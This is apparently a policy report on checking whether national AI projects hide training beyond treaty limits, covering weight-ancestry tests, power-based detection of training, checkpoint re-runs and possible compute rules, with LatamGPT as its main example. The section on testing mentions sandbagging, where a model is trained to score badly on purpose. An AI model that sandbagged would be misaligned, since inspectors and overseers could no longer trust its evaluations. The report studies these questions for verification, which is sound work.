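Under the formula, a modest score can be overwhelming evidence. Zhang and Goldstein took a small Qwen model with 896 dimensions, replaced its tokenizer, set the new token numbers to zero and continued pretraining. For $n=896$, the p-value falls below 1 only when the score exceeds about 102. After 1.64 billion tokens the score was 94.5, which gave no evidence of the model's origin. After 3.28 billion it was 179.6, with a p-value of about $10^{-4750}$, because the new token numbers had taken on the orientation of the inherited layers. A national project that replaced its tokenizer completely would probably pass the threshold early in its run, although larger models may need more text.

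The method classified every pair correctly on LeaFBench, a public collection for testing such methods. HuRef's AUC there was 0.994 and REEF's was 0.896, both well above their scores in the *AWM* trial. These figures depend heavily on which models are tested, so a treaty agency would need a test set with many long continued-pretraining runs. Zhang and Goldstein also linked DeepSeek-V3.1 to its predecessor but found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which another company developed independently. So the method also works on the large sparse models that a government might choose as a base.

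The researchers then trained four small models from two sets of random starting weights, using two sets of text for each. Models matched if and only if they had the same starting weights, regardless of the text they had trained on. A match therefore shows that two models share starting weights, which is a slightly weaker claim than that one was built from the finished base model. But a project that had access only to the published model could share its starting weights only by building on that model, so in that case a match does show descent.

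### Models with a changed structure

Some projects also add layers to a model or cut it down, as Domyn did with Colosseum and Domyn-Large. The published tests handled both kinds of change. Zhang and Goldstein correctly worked out that SOLAR-10.7B was built from the first 24 and last 24 layers of Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

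The hardest case in the *AWM* trial was Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta made by removing most of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model and training the rest further. Its score was 12 standard deviations from the average for unrelated pairs, but that corresponds to a similarity of about 4 percent, not far above the 1.5 percent that one unrelated pair reached. Zhang and Goldstein's method found the same relationship with a p-value of about $10^{-6918}$, so inspectors would benefit from using more than one test.

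A developer might also alter a model to hide its origin, and Zhu and colleagues have a second test for this. It has no exact error rate, but on 141 unrelated pairs its results were spread almost as evenly as true p-values would be. It also recognised a related model after they had replaced and retrained parts of it, one layer at a time. Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to a Llama model's token numbers. When the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 54 percent to 26, close to guessing, their own match was still at 99 percent of its maximum.

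These results don't cover every possible alteration, because nobody can list them all. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some might escape their current method. Failing to find a match is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, especially if the developer had a reason to hide it.

### Does the change in parameters show how much training followed?

An inspector might hope to estimate the length of a run from how far the parameters have moved. After $T$ training steps, the total movement is

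$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t u_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $u_t$ is the direction that the training algorithm chooses at step $t$. The distance depends on all three quantities. If every step points the same way, 100 times as many steps move the model 100 times as far. If the directions are random, they move it only 10 times as far. The learning rate can vary just as much between honest projects. The Finnish and Estonian teams trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama at peak rates that differed by a factor of six.

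The distance between the original and finished weights could at most give a rough minimum for the number of training steps. If each step can move a parameter only by about the learning rate, and the developer has declared that rate truthfully, a large distance requires at least a certain number of steps. But an agency enforcing a cap needs to know the maximum, which the distance can't provide because a long run may move the weights only slightly.

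The few available measurements fit this. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports two fine-tuning runs of about 1,800 steps each, which moved the parameters by 10.1 and 14.6. The runs seem to have used different models, which may explain the gap, but an inspector would face such differences too.

The *AWM* scores are better for comparison because they cover much longer training runs. The similarities below are estimated from the published distances in standard deviations, using models for which Zeng and colleagues give both similarity and distance.

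| Model | Base | Further tokens | Distance from unrelated pairs (standard deviations) | Similarity to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | Gemma 7B | 500 billion | 269 | 76% |
| CodeGemma 2B | Gemma 2B | 500 billion | 198 | 56% |
| Code Llama 7B | Llama 2 7B | 520 billion | 251 | 71% |
| Llemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | 700 billion | 250 | 71% |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | Qwen2 7B | 700 billion | 183 | 52% |
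| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 trillion | 178 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 5.5 trillion | 135 | 38% |

The longest run has the lowest similarity, so the score is at least loosely related to training length. But two runs of 700 billion tokens gave 71 and 52 percent, and two of 500 billion gave 76 and 56, so a similarity of 52 percent could come from 500 billion tokens or a trillion.

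Llemma is the most informative case because its developers started from Code Llama. By Zeng and colleagues' count, Llemma was trained on 180 billion more tokens than Code Llama, and that difference alone is larger than Finland's entire run. Yet Llemma's similarity to Llama 2 was only about a tenth of a percentage point lower than Code Llama's. If a state declared the first 520 billion tokens and hid the next 180 billion, this score would not reveal the hidden training.

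P-values are no better as a measure of how long continued pretraining lasted. In the experiment with the replaced tokenizer, the p-value fell from about $10^{-4750}$ at 3.28 billion tokens to $10^{-20806}$ at 12 billion, so more training made the link to the base model clearer.

There seems to be no published method for estimating training tokens or FLOP from the change in a model's parameters. An agency could try to develop one by training the same base model on known amounts of text and recording how its parameters change. But the results would apply only to similar data and learning rates, and a full-length reference run would use as much computation as the run under inspection.

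### Which false declarations can the tests expose?

| What the state declares | What it did | Would an ancestry test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| An adaptation of a named base | Trained a new model from random parameters | Yes, because the model wouldn't match the base |
| A new model trained from scratch | Adapted an existing model | Yes, if inspectors have the real base to compare |
| An adaptation of a named base | Kept some components and trained the rest from random parameters | Only if inspectors compare every component |
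| An adaptation on 100 billion tokens | Trained on a trillion | No |
| One run on a public base | Had already trained that base further in secret | No |

A state that passed off a new model as an adaptation would be the easiest to catch, because it would have to name a base model and the comparison would find no match. Heavy alteration might in principle explain a missing match, but an honest state would want to show one and could reasonably be asked to. The accuracy figures apply less directly here than in copyright disputes, because the researchers designed and tested their methods for developers who deny that a model has an ancestor. None of the three papers tests whether someone could make an unrelated model look like a descendant.

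A developer might instead claim that a model built on an existing one was trained from scratch, which is closer to the kind of lie the tests were made to catch. Chile would have a reason to claim this about LatamGPT under MIRI's draft, which sets a higher limit for new models. But comparing LatamGPT's weights with Llama's would show that it isn't new.

Models that inherit only some of their weights need more careful inspection. Almost all of Solar Open 2's parameters started from random values, but the parts that Upstage copied into it include those that *AWM* and Zhang and Goldstein's method examine first. Either method would therefore probably show a clear link. Inspectors would need separate results for each layer and component, which Zhu and colleagues' second test can provide for some parts of a model. They would also need a rule for how much inheritance makes a model an adaptation.

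Zhu and colleagues can't distinguish a direct descendant from a model that shares an ancestor, and Zhang and Goldstein can't tell which of two relatives is closer to a third. But better ancestry tests wouldn't help much with the last two rows of the table. If Chile had secretly trained Llama on a trillion tokens before starting its declared run, the finished model would still match Llama, as Chile had said it would. Inspectors could discover the extra training only from other evidence, such as chip use or checkpoints from the run.

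These tests wouldn't need much computing power. The *AWM* comparison takes less than 30 seconds on a single NVIDIA 3090 graphics card, and Zhang and Goldstein's method handles one pair of matrices at a time. A government that refused to hand over its parameters could let inspectors run the tests inside its own data centre, but the inspectors would have to be able to confirm that the files they tested were those of the model in use.

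## Can inspectors check a run while it is under way?

Inspectors who watch only the chips can tell that a model is training, but probably not whether it started from random parameters or from Llama. They would need the developer's starting weights, data and checkpoints to find that out and to catch the hidden extra training that ancestry tests miss. Researchers have proposed a procedure for checking such records and tested its main steps, but mostly on models with no more than a billion parameters.

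### What power and traffic can show

Training uses chips differently from serving a finished model to users. When serving a model, chips run only the forward pass, which turns text into predictions. In training, they also run a backward pass to calculate gradients, then update the parameters. When many chips train one model together, they stop about once a second to exchange gradients, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle.

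Researchers have tested whether an inspector could recognise these patterns. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. Inspectors could trust these readings only if the hardware stopped the operator from changing them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around a chip's power cables. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but fitted the detection software only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre.

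| Experiment | Readings | Work tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | built-in sensors, once a second | about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip, including training of models with up to 70 billion parameters | 98.2% correct |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | current probe, 10 million a second | 17 models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, on one H200 | 97% correct on models new to the classifier |
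| Kimpson | current probe, 200,000 a second | one model of 168 million parameters, on one H200 | found all 188 hidden episodes of training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Kimpson and colleagues | power meter, 20 a second | simulated data centre | found at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms |

Deliberate disguise reduced Rahman and Tajdari's detection accuracy to between 43 and 87 percent in the hardest cases, although they still recognised at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips at once. The disguise methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

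Even an accurate classifier could raise too many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misclassified about 3 percent of other work as training. If that rate applied to every half-minute, a chip that only served a model would set off almost 90 false alarms a day. Kimpson reduced the problem by raising an alarm only when three out of five consecutive readings looked suspicious.

None of these experiments tried to separate pretraining from continued pretraining. All of Gargiulo and Kulp's examples of training were fine-tuning, and Rahman and Tajdari put fine-tuning in the same class as other training. There is little reason to expect that a classifier could tell pretraining and continued pretraining apart, because both perform the same matrix multiplications in the same order. Network traffic should also look the same, since a 70-billion-parameter model exchanges the same amount of gradient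 data whether it started from random weights or from Llama.

A long run on raw text would presumably have the rhythm of pretraining even if it started from an existing model's parameters, so inspectors probably couldn't identify continued pretraining by the rate of its steps. The simulation by Kimpson and colleagues does give fine-tuning a slower cycle than training, at 0.3 to 0.7 steps per second compared with 0.5 to 1.5, but those ranges overlap and are assumptions rather than measurements. The cycle depends on things like model size, the amount of text per step and how the chips share the work.

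Kimpson's approach also becomes less useful once a facility has permission to train. It works because the permitted work is serving a model or idling, so any training stands out. In Chile's case the permitted work would be training, and training on another 100 billion tokens would look the same as training on the first 100 billion. Kimpson found that the monitor could miss hidden training if the recordings of permitted work contained training.

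Monitoring could still show when a facility's chips were training and for how long. If a team declared one month of training followed only by serving the model, signs of training in the third month would be a good reason to investigate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and serving may become harder to tell apart as their signatures converge.

### The starting parameters and the early loss

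A run from scratch and a run on Llama differ in their starting parameters, and usually in their data and total computation. The quickest sign of a random start is the loss in the first few steps. A model with random parameters guesses almost uniformly, so its starting loss depends on the size of its vocabulary, as with Upstage's Solar. For Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, the loss starts near

$$-\ln\frac{1}{128{,}256} = \ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.8.$$

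A trained model starts with a far lower loss. If it typically gave the correct token a probability of one in eight, for example, its loss would start at $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$.

Inspectors could also check the first entry in the training log by running the declared base model on the first declared batch of text and comparing the loss with the one the developer recorded. For a 70-billion-parameter model and a batch of 4 million tokens, this takes about $5.6\times10^{17}$ FLOP, or 24 minutes on one H100 at 40 percent utilisation. If the team had started from a version with more training, the two losses would probably differ.

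A high starting loss doesn't always mean that the model started from random weights. If a project replaces the tokenizer and sets the output weights for all the new tokens to zero, the model gives every token the same probability. The loss then starts as high as in a run from scratch, even though the inner layers come from the base model. A developer can also falsify the log, so inspectors need a way to check it against the training itself.

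### How to check a declared run

Two papers from 2023 supply most of the method. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system for verifying international limits on training, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed and tested ways to check a developer's account of a single run. More recently, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues, has covered several of the same elements, including partial re-runs, checks on data and code, and compute accounting from physical sensors. For continued pretraining, the procedure could work like this:

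1. Before training, the developer names the base model and gives inspectors a cryptographic hash of its weights.
2. The developer commits to the training data with another hash, and declares the code, the settings and a FLOP budget.
3. During training, the software saves a checkpoint at regular intervals.
4. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compare the result with the checkpoint at the end.
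5. Inspectors compare the declared computation with the hours that the chips actually ran.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that software computes from a file. The hash is always the same for a given file but changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so inspectors could compute the hash from their own copy and check it against Chile's declaration.

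Hashing the base model would replace a safeguard in the original proposals. Shavit suggests requiring developers to generate their starting parameters from a short declared number, so that nobody could present the last part of a long run as the whole run. Choi and colleagues use a similar rule. Continued pretraining can't follow it, because it starts from parameters that someone has already trained. If the base is public, the hash serves the same purpose, since everyone can see where the run began. If the base is private, such as a government's own earlier model, the hash identifies the starting file but doesn't show how much training went into it, so inspectors would also need the records of the earlier run.

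A hash also allows a developer to commit to text without showing it. Choi and colleagues combine the hashes of all the documents $d_1,\dots,d_a$ into one number:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\dots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $\circ$ joins strings together and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number that the developer picks. The training software uses $s$ to shuffle the documents. If the developer later changed even one document in its declaration, the formula would produce a completely different order, which wouldn't fit the checkpoints.

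This random order would be awkward for LatamGPT, whose team planned to train in two phases and choose the order of its text. But the method also works for several datasets in sequence, so the team could commit to each phase separately and shuffle the documents only within a phase.

To compare a repeated interval with the original, Choi and colleagues use the error

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}.$$

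Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the developer's checkpoints at the start and end of the interval, and $\hat W_i$ is the result the inspectors get when they repeat it. The numerator is the distance between $W_i$ and $\hat W_i$, and the denominator is the average distance the parameters moved. An error of 0.05 means the two results differ by 5 percent of that average distance.

Even an honest developer's error won't be zero. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, $1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004$ gives 1.00 when added from left to right, because rounding removes each small number. It gives 1.01 if the two small numbers are added first. The order can vary between repeats of the same training, and the differences build up over many steps. Inspectors therefore need a tolerance wide enough to accept honest repeats but narrow enough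 to catch undeclared text.

Choi and colleagues found that such a tolerance was possible in experiments on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, for 18 intervals in all. They then added undeclared text to one interval, either an extra 50 percent of the same kind or an extra 5 percent of computer code. When they repeated the interval with only the declared text, the result was noticeably further from the saved checkpoint than honest repeats were from each other.

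That is encouraging, but their run started from random parameters, and LatamGPT's used about 19,000 times as much computation. Neither 2023 paper shows how wide the tolerance would have to be for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on hundreds of chips.

### How many intervals would inspectors need to repeat?

Suppose the Chilean team had saved 100 checkpoints, one every 3 billion tokens. If each checkpoint stored three 32-bit numbers per parameter (its value and two averages that common training algorithms need), all 100 would take up about 84 terabytes. Inspectors could repeat five randomly chosen intervals using 5 percent as much computation as the original run. If a third of the intervals contained undeclared text, the inspectors would have an 87 percent chance of repeating at least one that did. If only five of the 100 intervals contained undeclared text, the chance would be 23 percent,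 and inspectors would have to repeat 37 intervals to raise it to 90 percent.

Inspectors can use tests that need less computation to help choose which intervals to repeat. One such test measures how far the parameters moved between checkpoints. The distance from the base model to the finished one is a poor guide to the length of a run, but neighbouring intervals of one run should have similar text and learning rates, so they are easier to compare. In the GPT-2 experiments, the interval with extra text stood out clearly.

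Another test relies on the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues calculate

$$M(d,W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d.$$

On average, this number peaks at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the document, then fades. Inspectors could sample 1 percent of the text declared for each interval and check whether the number peaks when it should. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests require about 1.3 percent as much computation as the training itself. They also found the effect in Pythia, a family of open models, where it was clearer with 1 billion parameters than with 70 million.

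This test could expose a state that claimed to have used text it never trained on, but not one that did extra training, because inspectors can't test documents they don't have. Under a cap, a state would have more reason to hide training than to exaggerate it, so the repeated intervals matter more. The effect also seems to weaken when the learning rate gets low, which could be a problem for projects that keep the rate low throughout to limit forgetting.

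Choi and colleagues' method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training text during the run and nobody can commit to that text in advance. For example, inspectors could use the method on Cursor's continued pretraining but not on the reinforcement learning that followed.

### What would Chile declare?

LatamGPT's declaration would give Llama 3.1 70B as the base model and $1.26\times10^{23}$ FLOP as the budget. The hosting company Featherless names the dataset as LatamGPT Corpus 1.0 on its page for the model, *Llama 3.1 70B LatamGPT SFT 1.0*. The declaration could also state how much of the dataset was regional text. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), which tests models on Latin American culture, describes the data as Spanish, English and Portuguese, with a "significant portion" from the region,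 but doesn't give the shares.

The expected chip-hours are harder to declare. LatamGPT doesn't seem to have published a measured total, but several estimates are available from other 70-billion-parameter models. *Apertus* (2025), the Swiss team's technical report, gives $6.74\times10^{24}$ FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours for the main run. The team calls the GPU-hour figure an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and the loading of weights. It thinks a realistic figure that includes these would be 90 days on 4,096 chips, or about 8.8 million GPU-hours.

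| Basis for the estimate | Chip-hours for LatamGPT | Time on 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 40% utilisation | 88,000 | 29 days |
| *Apertus*, main run | 112,000 | 37 days |
| Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta's chip-hours | 140,000 | 46 days |
| *Apertus*, with overheads | 165,000 | 54 days |

The highest estimate is almost twice the lowest, a difference of 77,000 chip-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, that is enough for $1.1\times10^{23}$ FLOP, more than MIRI's draft treaty would allow for an entire post-training run. If inspectors relied only on the total hours and accepted anything in this range, they could miss a second run almost as large as the first.

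Inspectors could narrow the range by timing part of the real run. At 40 percent utilisation, 128 chips would take about seven hours to train on 3 billion tokens. If inspectors timed a few such intervals and each took seven hours, 100 intervals should take about 29 days, plus any recorded interruptions. They would have to measure the speed again after a change like Domyn's switch to 8-bit numbers.

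An honest mistake in the declaration could also look like a violation. If Chile had declared the six days on 128 chips that Florez planned for, the real run would have used roughly five to nine times what was declared. An agency should therefore check before training starts that the declared hours are physically possible.

Suppose instead that Chile declared 100,000 chip-hours and the monitors recorded 200,000 hours of training. At the declared speed, the extra hours would be enough to train on another 300 billion tokens, but they wouldn't prove that the team had done a second run. Trials, restarts and instruction tuning can easily use more hours than the final run, and in Estonia's project most of the GPU-hours went on work other than the two main runs. Inspectors would have reason to ask which jobs used the extra hours, and could then check those jobs' records in the same way.

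Shavit's proposal would give inspectors independent evidence to compare with those records. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and record a hash of the copy. If each chip did this about once every ten days, as Shavit assumes, 128 chips would record about 370 hashes in 29 days. The developer would have to produce the copy behind each hash and show which run it came from. A copy that didn't fit any declared run would be much stronger evidence of hidden training than a surplus of hours.

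Developers would have to keep such records for small runs too, because inspectors can't tell from a fragment of a model how long its training run was. The chips would also need secure built-in software, which many chips already sold lacked when Shavit wrote. This part of the proposal is a design that Shavit did not test on real chips.

### Could a country keep its training text confidential?

Some national projects, such as Dicta's and Ukraine's, couldn't easily let foreign inspectors read their data. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* describes LatamGPT's regional text as "permissioned", but a library that let Chile train on its collection may not have agreed to let another government see it.

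Shavit suggests a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would at first hand over only hashes. Later it would load the text and checkpoints onto the cluster, where software would confirm that they match the hashes, rerun the chosen training intervals and report whether they passed. Other software could report the share of each language or the amount of code without showing anyone the documents.

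Such a cluster would need enough computing power to repeat parts of the training. Repeating five of LatamGPT's 100 intervals would take about 4,400 chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation, or six days on 32 chips. The cluster would also need hardware that can reproduce the original training closely enough. The Estonian team trained on AMD chips, so an agency with only NVIDIA chips would first have to find out how much the different hardware changes the results. Shavit expects that keeping compatible clusters could be quite difficult. Choi and colleagues assume that the inspectors can see the data and keep it secure. They leave the confidentiality problem to later work.

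### Undeclared chips and small projects

These checks depend on knowing which chips a country has. Shavit would track specialised AI chips from the factory to their owners, then inspect a random sample. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a prohibited run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 10}{1-e^{-3}}\cdot\frac{365\,C}{d}$$

inspections a year. Here $C$ is the number of chips in the country and $d$ is the number of chip-days that the run would take at full speed. The $\ln 10$ comes from the 90 percent chance, and $1-e^{-3}$, about 0.95, is the probability that a chip has recorded at least one hash in the past 30 days.

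Smaller runs leave traces on fewer chips, so they require more inspections. By Shavit's calculation, inspectors in a country with 100,000 H100s would have to make about 770 inspections a year to catch runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP, and about 76,000 to catch runs of $10^{23}$ FLOP, the draft's post-training limit. The calculation covers only runs of at least twice the chosen size, so a run like LatamGPT's, at 126 percent of the limit, could require even more.

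Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover 10 million chips worldwide if they were looking for runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Under the same assumptions, enforcing a limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP would take about 23,000 inspectors. Shavit designed the system for large-scale training and accepts that it can't cover small runs, especially on consumer chips that nobody tracks. Random chip inspections would therefore be an expensive way to enforce a limit as low as MIRI's, and an agency would have to depend more on other evidence, such as the power use of known facilities or reports from employees.

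Declared small projects are much easier to check. Estonia's Llama-based run would take about 1,600 H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation, or around $6,500 at LatamGPT's price per chip-hour, so an agency could afford to repeat all of it. Most of the cost would be staff time to visit the site, arrange secure access to the text and get another team's code to run. A smaller run wouldn't reduce that work much. CNAS already counts about 63 government-backed model projects, and companies and universities that train above the reporting threshold would need the same checks.

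## What rule would separate language adaptation from disguised training?

A rule based on a training run's purpose or language is unlikely to separate language adaptation from disguised training reliably. A better rule would limit the total computation that developers add to a model and require tests of what the model can do during and after training, though it would still miss some ways of making a model stronger.

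*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses the phrase "disguised model retraining" for taking a model that is below a regulatory threshold and training it further on general-purpose text. Each run is below the threshold, but a single run with the same total compute would have crossed it. A ministry could describe this kind of retraining as language adaptation.

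The table applies five possible rules to LatamGPT (Run A), Domyn's Colosseum (Run B) and the hypothetical trillion-token run on DeepSeek-V3 (Run C). Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for national models, so the outcomes are inferences from the runs' estimated FLOP. The $10^{23}$ limit comes from MIRI's draft treaty, and the 15 percent figure from Pistillo and Villalobos, who proposed it for a different purpose. The other three rules are illustrations.

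| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most $10^{23}$ FLOP added | banned | banned | banned | data, checkpoints and chip-hours for the run |
| At most 15% of the base's computation added | permitted (2%) | banned (23 to 29%) | permitted (7%) | the same, plus the base's size and token count |
| At most $10^{25}$ FLOP in total, including the base | permitted ($6.4\times10^{24}$) | banned ($2.3$ to $2.4\times10^{25}$) | permitted ($3.5\times10^{24}$) | the same, for every model in the line of descent |
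| Exemption for registered language projects that use mostly local text | probably permitted | probably refused | depends on the text | all the training text |
| No clear gain in general ability | probably permitted | unknown | unknown | the weights before, during and after training |

### Limits on computation

A fixed cap on added computation is the easiest of these rules to enforce, because inspectors need records of only one run. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that developers can also estimate computation before training starts, and that outsiders can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. They consider limits on computation hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less normally gets a weaker model. That is true of training from scratch but less true of adaptation, where a team can add less computation to a stronger base and still finish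 with a better model.

A fixed compute cap also allows more capable models as the available base models improve. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP at the end of 2024. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 such models by the end of 2028. If developers publish the weights of even a few of them, a team could spend the same $10^{23}$ FLOP training a much stronger base model than Llama 3.1.

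Pistillo and Villalobos would compare the added computation with the base's. They start from a scaling law in which

$$\frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}} = \left(\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}\right)^{-0.15}.$$

Loss varies by about 1 percent for other reasons, so they looked for a fall of 2 percent, which is unlikely to be chance. That takes $0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$ times the original computation, a 14.4 percent increase that they rounded up to 15. They wanted a US reporting threshold to include further training once it passed 15 percent of the original computation, whether in one run or several, but they did not propose banning it.

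By this formula, LatamGPT's run should have lowered the loss by about 0.3 percent, Run C by 1 percent and Colosseum's by 3 to 4 percent. But the formula assumes that the added text resembles the text the model was already trained on. NVIDIA's 300-billion-token experiment added less than 4 percent to its base model's training. The formula predicts that this would lower the loss by about half a percent, but the average score on four tests rose by 7 points. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge such exceptions and cite UL2R, a method that changes the training objective and can greatly improve a model by adding 0.1 to 1 percent to the original computation.

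Like the European one-third rule, the share rule allows too much training when the base model is large. Fifteen percent of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about $5.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, more than five times what MIRI's draft would allow for a new model.

Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the count. They argue that scaling laws describe pretraining and that measuring every later version would be very burdensome. They also say that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of pretraining computation, and at most about 14 percent in the cases they knew of, except for a small robotics model. Colosseum exceeds that on every published account, so their argument about size doesn't work for continued pretraining. Their argument about burden is stronger. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face, and no agency could follow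 them all.

A cap on a model's total training computation, including the base model's, would stop developers from splitting a large run into small ones, but it would affect honest projects arbitrarily. Under a limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP, a team could train Llama 3.1 70B on almost 9 trillion more tokens, but nobody could train Llama 3.1 405B any further because it is already over the limit. It would make more sense to count only the computation added since the treaty began, keeping a running total from each model to the models derived from it.

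Even that count would leave out knowledge that a model gets from another model's outputs, a process called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60 percent less computation. A language project is doing some distillation when it has a stronger model write its Finnish textbooks. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a saving of up to tenfold. But if LatamGPT's team had used even a little distillation, a tenfold correction would put the model above the draft's limit for new models.

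Critics doubt that any fixed number can last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, suggests using thresholds that change over time, alongside other criteria. Heim and Koessler agree that computation is a very crude proxy for risk, but think it works well as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. They also argue that stricter consequences should have higher thresholds, whereas MIRI's draft imposes a ban at a low threshold.

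### A language project full of mathematics and code

Finland's Poro 2 is the hard case for an exemption for language adaptation. The project really did aim to improve a model's Finnish, and it clearly succeeded. But only 30 percent of its training text was Finnish. The rest was English, code and mathematics, which helped preserve the model's other abilities.

If an exemption required most of the training text to be in the local language, Finland's application would fail. The team could remove 65 billion tokens of English, code and mathematics, but the model would probably forget more of what it already knew. The team could also train on its 50 billion Finnish tokens three times, raising their share to 57 percent. That would take 60 percent more computation and probably lower the English scores. A third option would be to translate the mathematics into Finnish. None of these changes would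 make the run safer, and the translated mathematics would affect the model's mathematical ability about as much as the original.

The same exemption would be easy to abuse. If it required 90 percent local text, a team training on 300 billion tokens, the size of LatamGPT's dataset, could still include 30 billion tokens of any other data. That is more than ten times the size of the question-answer set that accounted for much of NVIDIA's improvement. Inspectors could ask for better statistics on the text, but Heim and Koessler point out that there is no objective or standardised way to measure data quality.

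Purpose is no better as a criterion, because a state can honestly want a model for its national language and still train one that is more capable in general. Ukraine's project is plainly meant to produce a good Ukrainian-language model, but it may also have military uses.

An agency might instead accept English, code and mathematics as long as they only preserved what the model already knew. But the same text can preserve one model's abilities and improve another's. When Estonia trained Llama and Apertus on nearly the same mixture, Llama's general knowledge scores fell slightly and Apertus's rose. An inspector couldn't have predicted both results even by reading every document in the mixture, so the agency would have to test the models.

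Registration would still be useful because it would make a state commit to its text and settings before training, but it shouldn't exempt a project from the tests.

### Testing before and after training

Tests could distinguish runs whose descriptions look alike. The Finnish 70B model's MMLU score barely changed, while NVIDIA's rose by 4.5 points. An agency concerned with general ability would have some reason to look into NVIDIA's result and no reason to worry about the Finnish one, even though the Finnish run used more than twice as much computation.

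The tests would have to compare models at the same stage of training, which Araujo couldn't do when comparing LatamGPT with Llama. Inspectors could fine-tune the base model and the new model on the same examples. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes $4.2\times10^{20}$ FLOP, about a third of a percent of LatamGPT's training run.

They would also need enough questions. If two models each answer a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, chance alone can produce a gap of roughly

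$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

in 95 percent of comparisons. For a test of 250 questions with scores around 80 percent, like the Spanish mathematics test that Araujo used, that is 7 points. For his reasoning test, with almost 12,000 questions, it is a little over 1 point. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the margin, but a short test would miss most of the gains seen in continued pretraining.

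Scores also depend on how much computation a model may use to answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold might match models above it if it uses more computation per answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer can usually replace about 100 times as much training, though an older model may not be able to make good use of that much extra. Inspectors should therefore test both models with small and large computation budgets, in case the new training improves scores only with a large one.

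Even careful tests can't prove that an ability is absent. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question's wording can change the answer a lot, and that companies could train models to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A state that wanted its model to pass would have an incentive to do this. Fine-tuning the model on the tested subjects might bring out a hidden ability, but it isn't guaranteed to. Even if the state is honest, a test right after continued pretraining can understate what later reinforcement learning will bring out, as Cursor's experiments suggested.

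MIRI raises the most serious objection, which is that a test after training may come too late. Testing during the run would reduce that risk. If inspectors tested LatamGPT after each tenth of its run, or every 30 billion tokens, they could stop training when a result was worrying. The state could also agree to keep the weights inside the monitored facility until the final test.

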